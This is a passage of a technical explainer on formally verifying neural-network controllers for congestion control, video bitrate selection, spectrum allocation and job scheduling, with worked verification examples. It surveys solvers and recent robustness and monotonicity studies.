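# Verifying neural network controllers in communication networks, and whether the proofs hold after deployment

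## Learned network controllers and what it means to verify one

Communication networks rely on software to repeatedly decide how fast a computer may send data, what picture quality a video player should request, and how much radio spectrum each group of phones receives. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand, but over the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks to make them. A learned controller is such a neural network together with the code around it.

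Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. For a learned controller, a proof might establish that the neural network never lowers the sending rate while all the measurements indicate an uncongested path. But the proof applies to a mathematical model, and much of the difficulty comes from the differences between that model and the real network, where traffic crosses cables and radio links shared with other users.

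### The control loop

Congestion control is the clearest example of what these controllers do. A computer sending a file across the internet cuts the data into packets, and the receiver returns acknowledgements for the packets that arrive. The sender has to choose a rate that is high enough to use the available capacity but not so high that packets queue at the slowest link on the path, which increases delay and, once the queue is full, causes packets to be discarded. The sender typically has no direct information about that link's capacity or the number of competing senders, so it has to adjust its rate using what it can measure from the returning acknowledgements.

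Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, gave the adjusting to a neural network and named the result Aurora. Aurora divides time into short intervals and holds the rate steady within each one. From the acknowledgements it computes three statistics per interval:

- the latency gradient, which tells whether delay is rising or falling, and how fast;
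- the latency ratio, which is the interval's average delay divided by the lowest average delay so far on the connection;
- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, so that 1 means no loss and 2 means that half the packets went missing.

The statistics from the last few intervals form the input vector, the list of numbers fed to the neural network. Ten intervals give thirty numbers, which the network turns into a single output *a*. If *a* is zero or positive, Aurora multiplies the old rate by 1 + 0.025*a*; if *a* is negative, it divides the old rate by 1 − 0.025*a*. An output of 2 raises the rate by 5 percent, and an output of −2 lowers it by a little under 5 percent.

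A higher rate may then lengthen the queue, which raises the latency ratio in the next interval and changes the input vector, and so the next action. Every controller in this field runs some version of this loop, in which it measures the network, decides, acts, and measures the consequences. The loop makes a controller harder to reason about than a program that labels photographs, where one answer has no effect on the next picture.

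*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) describes two other learned congestion controllers that appear often in the literature, Orca and Sage. Orca combines a neural network, which runs as an ordinary application, with congestion control code inside the Linux operating system. Sage learned from recordings of existing hand-designed algorithms and, once trained, makes the decisions itself.

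Adaptive video streaming has the same structure. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and offers each at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download. The player stores downloaded chunks in a buffer, and the video freezes if the buffer empties. Pensieve chooses among six bitrates, from 300 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second, based on the state of the buffer and recent download speeds.

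Radio spectrum is the scarce resource in a mobile network. Operators can divide the network into slices, each serving users with similar needs under its own service agreement. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) studies three controllers, including CMARS, which decides how many blocks of spectrum a slice receives. CMARS aims to use as few blocks as possible while meeting the slice's service agreement.

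Job scheduling is a data-centre task. DeepRM allocates a computing cluster's processors and memory to jobs. At each step, it either starts one of the waiting jobs or starts none.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Most of these neural networks are feedforward networks, the simplest kind. A feedforward network consists of layers of units called neurons, each holding one number. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

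Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. Set both inputs to 1. The neurons in the first hidden layer then compute

ReLU(1·1 + 2·1 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5·1 + 1·1 + 2) = ReLU(−2) = 0.

The same procedure gives 0 and 9 in the second hidden layer. The output neuron, which has no activation function, multiplies the 9 by −2 and returns −18. A real controller has more neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. Once we know which ReLUs return zero and which return their input unchanged, we can write the whole calculation as one linear formula, and many verification methods use this fact.

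The weights come from training. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts in a real or simulated environment, and after each action it receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the outcome. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The result is a policy, a function from observations to actions.

Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. One extra percentage point of loss lowers the reward by 20 points, as do 20 extra milliseconds of latency, and two more packets per second offset either one. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator, with a single sender on links whose capacity never changed during a run. The process includes no explicit rule such as "never speed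 up when half the packets are missing". The reward discourages that behaviour in the situations the simulator happens to produce, but doesn't forbid it.

### Good averages and rare failures

Because training maximises an expected value, a policy can score very well and still fail badly in rare situations. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, found such a case for Sage. On a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage backed off sharply after each loss and achieved 94 percent less throughput than BBR, a widely used hand-designed algorithm that stayed close to the link's capacity. If one test run in a thousand went this way and the runs were otherwise alike, average throughput would fall by about 0.1 percent, too little to notice in a benchmark.

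Hè and colleagues searched for the conditions that maximise regret, the gap in performance between the learned controller and the best of several hand-designed algorithms under identical conditions. This excludes plain outages, in which every algorithm does badly. They found losses of 43 to 64 percent for Sage, Pensieve and a load balancer named Park. These figures measure how bad the failures can get, but not how often users would encounter them.

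Ordinary benchmarking has found milder failures. Mazilu and colleagues ran 6,270 data flows over 404 hours and found that learned congestion controllers could fill a link while mostly keeping delay low, but fell behind when capacity and delay changed during a connection. They also found the learned controllers resistant to packet loss unrelated to congestion, which seems at odds with the collapse that Hè and colleagues provoked in Sage. Both results can be right, because the two teams tested different conditions and a benchmark misses failures that occur only under conditions it doesn't test.

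Such holes can be expected at the edge of the training range, but they do not always appear there. Aurora trained on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second and still worked well at 128. It did poorly at a delay of one millisecond, because real packet processing added timing noise that the simulator left out. Jay and colleagues listed fairness, safety and generalisation among the obstacles to real-world use.

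In CMARS, Zangooei and colleagues found a lightly loaded state in which the policy gives a slice 3 units of spectrum. Changing the inputs, which all lie between 0 and 1, by no more than 0.001 can raise that to 29 units, nearly all the spectrum available. Measurement noise could easily be that large. They found this state by using a solver to analyze the neural network, rather than by running the controller until the state occurred.

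### The verification query

That question has a standard form. A verification query consists of a neural network *N*, a condition *P* on its input and a condition *Q* on its output, where *Q* describes the output that must not occur. The query asks whether any input *x* exists for which *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) both hold. There are two possible answers:

- UNSAT (unsatisfiable): no such input exists, so the requirement holds everywhere in the region that *P* describes.
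- SAT (satisfiable): such an input exists, and the verifier returns one. This is a counterexample.

For the claim that the toy neural network's output is always positive, *P* places no restriction on the inputs, and *Q* is "the output is zero or less". The answer is SAT, since inputs of 1 and 1 give an output of −18.

An UNSAT answer takes more work because it has to cover infinitely many inputs. For example, the first hidden neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 1). If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the sum is smallest when both are 0, where it equals 1, so the neuron's value cannot drop below 1. This argument covers every input in this range without testing any of them. Verifiers do this on a much larger scale, and they sometimes run out of time and return no answer.

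Testing runs the controller on chosen cases, so it can expose a fault but can't show that none remain. Trying every combination of just ten values for each of Aurora's thirty inputs would take 10³⁰ runs. However, testing can use the actual code on an actual network, while a verifier works on a description of them.

A controller can have a proved property and still perform badly. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a neural network with the same output for every input would pass their checks for stability under small input changes. Such a network would be useless, so a proof of this kind belongs alongside evidence that the controller does its job.

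### Why these controllers suit verification

In the worst case, the computation needed to answer a query grows exponentially with the number of neurons. When Eliyahu and colleagues built their verification tool, whiRL, in 2021, the best methods could handle at most tens of thousands of neurons, and usually only for small input regions. Network controllers have far fewer neurons than that. The neuron counts below for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM come from Eliyahu and colleagues, and the count for CMARS is calculated from the layer sizes that Zangooei and colleagues report.

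| Controller | Input | Output | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | a grid of resource use and waiting jobs | start a given job, or wait | 20 |
| Aurora | 30 numbers, with ten intervals of history | change in sending rate | 48 |
| CMARS | 19 numbers | one of 15 or 30 allocation levels | 64 or 96 |
| Pensieve | 25 numbers | one of six bitrates | 384 |

The neural networks can be small because engineers have already chosen informative inputs for them. Aurora receives a latency ratio, which carries information about congestion, whereas an image classifier has to find useful patterns in raw pixels. Designed inputs also make requirements easier to write. "If the latency ratio is near 1 and no packets are missing, do not slow down" translates almost directly into a condition on the input vector, but nobody can define a picture of a cat in terms of pixel values. DeepRM is a partial exception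 because its input is a grid, although each cell has a definite meaning.

Time limits also keep neural networks small in radio equipment. A base station has to choose a data rate for each phone according to current radio conditions, a task known as link adaptation. Soldati, Tatino and colleagues (2026), in *When AI has no time to think*, put the total time for all the phones a unit is serving at roughly 10 to 30 microseconds in the common mid-band frequencies. A neural network of half a million to a million parameters overran the limit on both processors they tried. One of about 115,000 parameters was also too slow, so they used it only to train much smaller neural networks, down to 3,500 parameters, which imitated it with little loss of performance. They argue that faster hardware alone will not remove the constraint.

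Hè and colleagues, however, consider it impractical to formally verify how much throughput Sage will deliver, which is what an operator would most like to know. A proof would have to model the neural network together with the operating system's packet timing, the queue and the changing link, over hundreds of round trips. A neural network's small size makes its outputs easier to verify, but helps much less in verifying how the communication network then behaves.

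### Where learned controllers run today

For years, learned congestion controllers were hardly used in production. Meta wrote in *Open-sourcing mvfst-rl*, its announcement of a research platform for congestion control, that it knew of no such system based on reinforcement learning in production. As late as October 2025, Mazilu and colleagues described learned congestion control as in its early days, while the hand-designed BBR and CUBIC, the Linux default, were in wide use.

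Learned controllers for mobile networks have since moved quickly from field tests to commercial use. In April 2025, the equipment maker Ericsson (2025) announced a first field test of learned link adaptation, conducted with Bell Canada. In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) reported large-scale commercial trials on T-Mobile's live 5G traffic, and a month later it began selling the feature as part of a software subscription. Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) reports more than 15 deployments and trials of the package worldwide. In August, SoftBank (2026) reported results from its commercial 5G network in Japan, where a trained model selects the downlink transmission rate in real time. Throughput rose by about 10 percent on average across the test locations, and by up to about 50 percent.

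Ericsson does not say in its 2026 announcements whether it trained these models with reinforcement learning. Soldati and colleagues at Ericsson use reinforcement learning for link adaptation in their research, but that research does not describe the product. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation for Quality of Experience Optimization in Real-Time Video Communication* describes a clearer case, a deployed system for video calls. Its neural network estimates the available bandwidth and was trained by reinforcement learning on about a million recorded traces from Microsoft Teams calls. NVIDIA has also run a congestion controller based on reinforcement learning on its network cards in a live cluster, according to *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*. The cards lack the computing power for the neural network, so NVIDIA converted it into decision trees,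 which run 500 times faster.

In some deployments, the learned component influences decisions only indirectly. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, LingXi, in *Towards User-level QoE*. Its neural network predicts when a viewer will give up on a video, and LingXi uses the prediction to tune an existing bitrate algorithm. The researchers tested it on 8 percent of the traffic of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform.

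All of these systems exist to make networks faster or more efficient. Safety-critical networks include the signalling links that tell trains whether they may proceed, the links that power-grid relays use to cut off a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and the radio and data links that aviation and the emergency services depend on. None of the deployments above controls rail signalling, grid protection or air traffic. The 5G systems come closest to a safety-critical role, since public mobile networks also carry emergency calls.

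Most published verification case studies concern performance, not danger to people. A controller that violates their requirements might give a viewer blurry video or leave half of a link's capacity unused. The term "safety property" can mislead, because verification researchers use it for any statement that some bad state never occurs, even if that state is only a job left waiting.

### From a proof to a deployed system

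Many things have to be right before an operator can rely on a proof. For example, one requirement that Eliyahu and colleagues wrote for Aurora is that it should eventually raise its sending rate when network conditions are excellent. Somebody has to judge that this is worth proving, and that judgement is not part of the mathematics.

Next, "excellent" has to be defined as a condition on the input vector. Eliyahu and colleagues chose latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01, latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01, and sending ratios of exactly 1, and they concede that such constants are fairly ad hoc. The proof doesn't cover a real connection with a latency ratio of 1.02, even if its user would consider it excellent.

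Because the requirement concerns a series of decisions, the proof also needs an environment model, a formal description of the measurements that may follow each action. The proof doesn't cover real network behavior that the model leaves out. If the model allows behavior that real networks can't produce, the verifier may report failures that could never happen.

Eliyahu and colleagues verified a modified version of Aurora. The original uses a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, which whiRL's underlying solver could not handle, so they replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. The new version earned similar rewards, but its weights are different, and the results hold only for that version.

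The last thing a proof can cover is the code as run, which includes the encoder that computes the input vector, the rounding of the arithmetic and any hand-written rules that override the output. This code can differ greatly from the original neural network. NVIDIA's network cards, for example, execute decision trees, and a proof about the company's original neural network would not, by itself, apply to them.

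## Proving a property of a single decision

The simplest properties to prove about a learned controller concern a single decision, because they require no model of the environment. Such a proof shows that the controller's action satisfies the property for every input vector in a region.

### A proof by hand

A controller with two inputs is small enough to verify on paper. Take a toy congestion controller that receives the latency gradient *g* and the sending ratio *r* (packets sent divided by packets delivered) and computes

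*h*₁ = ReLU(*r* − 1), *h*₂ = ReLU(10*g* + 0.5), *y* = −*h*₁ + 0.5·*h*₂.

The sender speeds up when *y* is positive and slows down when *y* is negative. It must slow down when loss is heavy and delay is roughly steady. Heavy loss here means *r* between 2 and 3, which corresponds to losing between half and two thirds of the packets, and steady delay means *g* between −0.01 and 0.01. These ranges form the condition *P* of the verification query, and the forbidden output *Q* is *y* ≥ 0.

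Interval propagation carries the ranges through the neural network one step at a time:

1. *r* − 1 lies between 1 and 2. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so *h*₁ also lies between 1 and 2.
2. 10*g* lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so 10*g* + 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and so does *h*₂.
3. *y* is largest when *h*₁ is smallest and *h*₂ is largest, which gives −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. It is smallest in the opposite case, at −2 + 0.2 = −1.8.

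The output therefore stays between −1.8 and −0.7. It never reaches zero, so the answer is UNSAT, and the sender slows down at every point in the region.

The result depends on the region. If *g* may rise to 0.2, then *r* = 2 gives *h*₂ = 2.5 and *y* = 0.25, and the sender speeds up even though half its packets are missing. This happens because growing delay pushes the toy controller's rate up when it should push it down. The proof is still correct for the narrow range of *g*, where this fault is too weak to outweigh the response to loss.

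### Where intervals fall short

Intervals are less useful when a requirement compares two decisions. Suppose extra loss should never raise the controller's output. Let *y* be the output at (*g*, *r*) and *y*′ the output at (*g*, *r* + *s*), where *s* lies between 0 and 0.1. The requirement is *y*′ − *y* ≤ 0. The range of *r* is still 2 to 3, but *g* now has a wider range, from −0.1 to 0.1.

The requirement holds because *h*₂ is the same in both decisions and cancels, leaving *y*′ − *y* = −*s*. Interval propagation can't prove this because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both decisions share the same *r* and *g*. It places *y* between −2 and −0.25 and *y*′ between −2.1 and −0.25, which allows a difference as large as 1.75.

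Interval propagation is sound, meaning it never reports a property as proved when the neural network can violate it. But it isn't complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

The remaining work is to handle ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative. In this region *r* − 1 is always positive, so the first ReLU is linear. The second ReLU's input, *z* = 10*g* + 0.5, ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the ReLU returns *z* at some points in the region and zero at others. The main families of solvers differ in how they treat such an undecided ReLU.

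### Case-splitting

Marabou is an open-source verifier that searches through cases. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes its core as an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a mix of logical and arithmetic constraints. Each undecided ReLU gives two cases. Once a case is chosen for each undecided ReLU, all the constraints are linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether they have a solution.

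Each of the two decisions in the toy example contains one undecided ReLU, which makes four cases. If both ReLUs return *z*, or both return zero, the difference is −*s*. In the two mixed cases, *z* must be both at least zero and at most zero, so *z* = 0 and the difference is again −*s*. No case allows a violation, so the query is UNSAT.

Marabou tries to avoid checking every case. At each stage it tightens the bounds on the neurons, which can fix a ReLU as active or inactive without a split. It also takes a candidate solution and tries to reduce its total violation of the ReLU constraints to zero. A candidate that reaches zero is a counterexample. If the search gets stuck, Marabou splits on the ReLU that most affects the total.

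When Marabou answers UNSAT, it can also produce a certificate, which is a tree of the cases it considered. Each final case comes with a combination of the linear constraints that contradicts the bounds on the variables. A separate checker confirms every contradiction, so the user doesn't have to trust the search. In the 2024 version, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features and not with parallel solving.

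### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To express an undecided ReLU this way, the encoding adds a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1. For the toy controller's second neuron the constraints are

*h*₂ ≥ 0, *h*₂ ≥ *z*, *h*₂ ≤ *z* + 0.5(1 − *b*), *h*₂ ≤ 1.5*b*.

Setting *b* = 1 forces *h*₂ = *z*, and setting *b* = 0 forces *h*₂ = 0. The constants 0.5 and 1.5 come from the range of *z*, so tighter bounds on the neurons give tighter constraints. A ReLU needs no *b* if the bounds on its input already show whether it is active.

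A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi can then search for a violation. It first allows each *b* variable to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. If this looser problem contains no violation, the property holds. Otherwise, the optimiser picks one *b* variable and checks the problem with it fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1.

### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

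Alpha-beta-CROWN keeps the idea of pushing bounds through the neural network but replaces intervals with linear formulas. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the method in a tutorial. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, two straight lines enclose its output:

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

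where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the toy controller the upper line is 0.75*z* + 0.375. (The mixed-integer program gives the same upper line when *b* may be a fraction.)

The verifier starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a bound written in terms of the inputs. Shared inputs can now cancel. With α = 0.75, the comparison of the two decisions becomes

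*y*′ − *y* ≤ −*s* + 0.5(0.75*z* + 0.375 − 0.75*z*) = −*s* + 0.1875.

The worst case has dropped from 1.75 to 0.1875, but that still isn't low enough for a proof.

Branch-and-bound tightens the bound by cutting the region into smaller boxes. The first cut halves the range of *g*. When *g* lies between 0 and 0.1, *z* is always positive, so the ReLU's state is fixed and the bound is −*s*, which completes the proof for this box. When *g* lies between −0.1 and 0, the bound is −*s* + 0.125, which is still inconclusive. Halving this box at *g* = −0.05, exactly where *z* changes sign, fixes the ReLU's state in both halves and completes the proof with two cuts and three boxes.

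The simplest rule that Li and colleagues describe for choosing a cut is to cut the longest side of the box. Here that side is *r*, so the verifier would halve *r* three times and create eight boxes before it first cut *g*, and none of those cuts would improve the bound. Another rule also weighs each side by its effect on the linear bound, though it doesn't always do better.

Alpha-beta-CROWN can tolerate some wasted cuts because a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. It usually searches quickly for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and only then starts cutting. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

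### Completeness and cost

Case-splitting and mixed-integer programming are complete for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Bound propagation is incomplete unless combined with branch-and-bound. Smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent are harder because they have no linear pieces to split into. Marabou has a separate mode that approximates them more and more closely, while alpha-beta-CROWN encloses them between lines, as it does with ReLU.

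In the worst case, *n* undecided ReLUs give 2ⁿ cases. Eliyahu and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth. Aurora's 48 neurons allow about 280 trillion cases, and comparing two decisions doubles the number of neurons and squares the number of cases. Good bounds usually rule out nearly all of these cases, but a wider input region leaves more ReLUs undecided and makes the enclosing lines looser, so the verifier has to split more often. Cutting the input region also leads to exponential growth, since halving each of Aurora's thirty inputs once produces over a billion boxes.

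Current tools nevertheless handle much more than those of 2021. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on common hardware and ranks alpha-beta-CROWN first. One set of 194 queries covers neural networks used in computer systems, including five that select video bitrates. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 194, while an older tool, nnenum, proved 22. This result doesn't apply directly to deployed controllers, because the benchmark's designers had simplified some of the neural networks so that verifiers could read them.

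A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. In the same competition, alpha-beta-CROWN answered all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But in a separate test of six classifiers trained to resist small input changes, it left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers can have bugs too. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. There was one such answer from alpha-beta-CROWN and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even a sound algorithm can be implemented incorrectly, so it is worth having certificates that a separate checker can confirm. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a long-term goal.

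### From points to ranges

Engineers can usually specify the correct action in advance only for extreme conditions, such as the heavy loss in the first toy requirement, where the controller should slow down. It is much less clear which bitrate Pensieve should choose when the buffer is half full and recent download speeds are mixed. Reinforcement learning is attractive in such cases because nobody has a list of correct answers.

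One way around this is to choose a particular input *x*₀, run the policy to see which action it takes, and check whether the action stays the same for all inputs close to *x*₀. Zangooei and colleagues call this a point property. These checks are usually quick, but each covers only a small neighbourhood, and somebody has to decide which points to check.

Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study of Decima, a learned job scheduler, in which researchers used Marabou to check whether users could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. Decima resisted this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined but failed for some. These results don't cover any other profiles.

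A symbolic property leaves the starting input free to vary over a whole range. Zangooei and colleagues built a framework, diffRL, for checking such properties with existing verifiers. Their general formula is

for all *x* in *X* and all *s* with *l*ᵢ ≤ *s*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ: *f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d*.

Here π is the policy, *X* is the range of inputs, and *s* is a change to the input, with separate limits for each entry. The function *f* compares the two resulting actions, and *d* is the largest acceptable difference. The formula requires only that two related decisions be consistent with each other, without specifying the correct action.

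Two kinds of property follow from different choices of *f* and the limits on *s*:

- Robustness means that small changes to the input should not cause large changes in the action. Every entry of *s* ranges from −ε to ε, and *f*(*y*, *z*) = |*y* − *z*|.
- Monotonicity means that the action should move in the expected direction. Only one entry of *s* may change, from 0 up to some limit. If a higher value should never lower the action, then *f*(*y*, *z*) = *y* − *z*, which is the size of any drop. (The paper's general definition prints *z* − *y* for this case, which would limit a rise instead, but its Aurora study uses the form given here.)

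The toy controller passes a robustness test, since changing each input by up to 0.01 changes *y* by at most 0.01 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.06. It also passes the monotonicity test for loss, as proved above, but fails the one for delay. At *r* = 2, raising *g* from 0 to 0.01 raises *y* from −0.75 to −0.70, although growing delay should never raise *y*. This fault lies inside the region where the first proof succeeded.

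The boundary between point and symbolic properties is not entirely sharp. Zangooei and colleagues classify the whiRL queries as point properties, although those queries allowed narrow input ranges, such as latency ratios from 1.00 to 1.01. The more important difference is that whiRL's users had to specify which actions were bad, whereas diffRL's users specify only how two actions should relate.

Standard tools are also starting to support comparisons between decisions. In 2026, the competition's common file format gained a way to describe properties involving several copies of one neural network. One new benchmark contains 50 monotonicity queries about neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. This shows that current tools can find violations of this kind, but it doesn't measure how often the aircraft system fails, because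 benchmark designers choose queries to test the verifiers.

### Two copies of the policy

To check a symbolic property, diffRL combines two copies of the policy into one larger neural network, with *x* as the input to the first copy and *x* + *s* as the input to the second. The verifier then searches for values of *x* and *s* that violate the property.

Policies that choose from a list of actions are harder to verify. Pensieve has six output neurons, one per bitrate, and picks the bitrate whose neuron has the highest value. A change in the input may change each value only slightly, but if the two highest values are nearly tied, a slight change can reverse their order and make the chosen bitrate jump. Most verifiers also can't directly express "the position of the largest output" when that position isn't known in advance.

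diffRL gets around this by asking a separate question about each pair of actions. First it lists every pair (*i*, *j*) that would violate the property if the first copy chose *i* and the second chose *j*. For each pair it then asks whether some *x* and *s* exist such that

*L*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *L*ₜ(*x*) and *L*ⱼ(*x* + *s*) ≥ *L*ₜ(*x* + *s*) for every action *t*,

where *L*ₜ is the output neuron for action *t*. With *i* and *j* fixed, these are ordinary linear comparisons that any of the solver families can handle. The decomposition adds no approximation. If every query is UNSAT the property holds, and a single SAT answer supplies a counterexample.

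Aurora needs different treatment because it adjusts its rate on a continuous scale. Its neural network outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the action is drawn at random from that distribution. The study counts a violation if the mean is at least 0.25 for one input and at most −0.25 for the related one, so that the policy is more likely than not to speed up in the first case and slow down in the second. When the means are exactly 0.25 and −0.25, each draw has the same sign as its mean with a probability of about 0.69, so both do about 48 percent of the time (the paper gives about 40 percent).

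The number of queries remains manageable because these controllers have few actions:

| Controller | What counts as a violation | Queries per monotonicity property | Queries for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | a shift of 3 or more of the 6 bitrates | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS, 15 levels | a shift of 8 or more units of spectrum | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS, 30 levels | a shift of 16 or more units of spectrum | 105 | 210 |
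| Aurora | a reversal of direction | 1 | 2 |

### What diffRL found

Zangooei and colleagues gave each query 600 seconds and classified it as safe, unsafe or, if time ran out, unknown. They used Marabou, Gurobi and alpha-beta-CROWN, but could not use Marabou on Pensieve because it could not read Pensieve's architecture. They allowed input changes of at most 0.01.

Two of the three properties for Pensieve require that neither higher measured throughput nor a fuller buffer cause a large drop in bitrate. The third is robustness. The researchers varied how much of each input's range the queries covered. At 60 percent coverage, a query includes only the middle 60 percent of every range. The solvers settled most queries at 60 and 80 percent. As coverage approached 100 percent, the share of unknown results grew considerably, most of all for robustness.

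A version of Pensieve with about 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward throughout training as one with about 103,000, but left about 45 percent fewer queries unresolved. At least for this controller, an operator can apparently get more proofs by using a smaller neural network, with little loss of performance.

The study also checked copies of Pensieve saved at different points in training. For the larger version, violations of the throughput property became less common and safe results more common as training continued. A few violations remained at the end, though, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training, so an operator who retrains the controller has to run the queries again. Later copies could also be harder to verify despite being the same size, because training had made their decision boundaries more complicated.

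CMARS produced the most striking violation, the jump from 3 units of spectrum to 29 in a lightly loaded slice. This is the counterexample for the query on the pair (3, 29), and it takes an input change of only 0.001, a tenth of what the study normally allowed. The fault also occurs under moderate load. In a second counterexample, from a version with 15 levels, a small change cuts the allocation from 9 units to 1 when queues are about half full.

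With 15 levels, the three-layer version of CMARS had substantially more violations and more unknown results than the two-layer version.

The Aurora tests used a retrained ReLU version with nine inputs, covering three intervals of history. Gurobi, Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN each proved all three properties at 70 percent coverage. At full coverage, Gurobi found a counterexample to each property, while the other two solvers ran out of time.

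Coverage of 70 percent means the middle 70 percent of each of nine ranges, which is 0.7⁹, or about 4 percent, of the total volume. The excluded part may include ordinary conditions. For example, a connection with no loss has the highest possible ratio of acknowledged to sent packets, so if the range ends at that value, trimming both ends excludes a healthy connection. The safe results at 70 percent are valid proofs, but they may not cover the conditions in which Aurora most often operates.

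Counterexamples need checking too, because a query can combine input values that rarely or never occur together. For example, Pensieve receives both the throughput and the download time of each recent chunk. A player derives both from the same download, but the throughput property changes one and holds the other fixed. Zangooei and colleagues suggest narrowing the query when a counterexample is unrealistic. Proofs aren't affected, because a property that holds for every combination also holds for the realistic ones.

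No solver was best in every case. For the larger Pensieve, about 60 percent of the resolved queries were resolved by only one of the two solvers. Gurobi resolved every query for the two-layer versions of CMARS, but on one three-layer version Marabou found up to 30 percent more violations. Running several solvers on the same queries is a simple way to get fewer unknown results. Since each solver is sound in principle, any conflict between their answers would also reveal a bug.

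### Why a constant policy passes

A policy that returns the same action *c* for every input passes every robustness and monotonicity test. Both decisions in the comparison are *c*, so their difference, whether signed or absolute, is zero and cannot exceed a tolerance *d* of zero or more. A version of CMARS that always gave a slice all the spectrum would pass, as would a version of Pensieve that always chose the lowest bitrate.

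These tests limit how a policy may respond to its inputs but don't require it to respond at all, so a policy that always takes the same action *c* can pass them. One remedy is to use diffRL's formula to compare the policy with a different, trusted one. This would expose a constant policy wherever the trusted policy's action differs enough from *c*.

Another remedy is to include requirements that demand opposite actions. A toy controller that always output −1 would satisfy "slow down under heavy loss" but would gradually bring the connection to a halt. It would fail a second requirement that the sender speeds up when *r* = 1 and *g* lies between −0.01 and 0.01. No controller with a constant output can satisfy both requirements, because the output must be negative in one region and positive in the other. The original toy controller satisfies the second requirement as well, because in that region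 *h*₁ is 0 and *y* lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

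## Proving behaviour over a sequence of decisions

A proof about a single decision holds every time the controller makes that decision. If a proof shows that Aurora always lowers its rate for a certain range of input vectors, it does so at the tenth decision as well as the first, whatever happened in between. Zangooei and colleagues note that their own results cover every history that could lead to an input in the verified range.

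Many requirements concern the combined result of a series of decisions. For example, a sender should eventually use the capacity available to it, and a video player with fast downloads should at some point leave the lowest bitrate. Checking a single decision can't show whether a controller meets such a requirement. Each action also changes the next input vector, so the proof has to describe how the communication network responds.

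### From one decision to twenty-four

The toy controller's output *y* is −0.7 or lower whenever the sending ratio *r* is between 2 and 3 and delay is steady. If the controller adjusts its rate by Aurora's rule, which divides the rate by 1 − 0.025*y* when *y* is negative, each such output divides the rate by at least 1.0175.

Suppose also that the link has constant capacity and a buffer so shallow that it drops excess packets almost at once. Delay then stays steady, and whenever the sender exceeds capacity, *r* equals its sending rate divided by capacity. A sender that starts at three times capacity has *r* = 3. As long as *r* has not dropped below 2, the sending rate after *n* decisions is at most 3/1.0175ⁿ times capacity. This limit is 2.01 after 23 decisions and 1.98 after 24, so the sender falls to twice capacity within 24 decisions.

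This bound is conservative because it uses the weakest permitted response at every decision, whereas the toy controller responds more strongly to heavier loss. Applying the controller's actual formula at each step reduces the worst case to 15 decisions.

The property no longer applies below twice capacity. With constant delay, *y* reaches zero at *r* = 1.25, so the sender settles 25 percent above capacity and loses one packet in five for the rest of the connection. The proof of the original property is correct, but it doesn't rule out this loss.

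### States, transitions and properties

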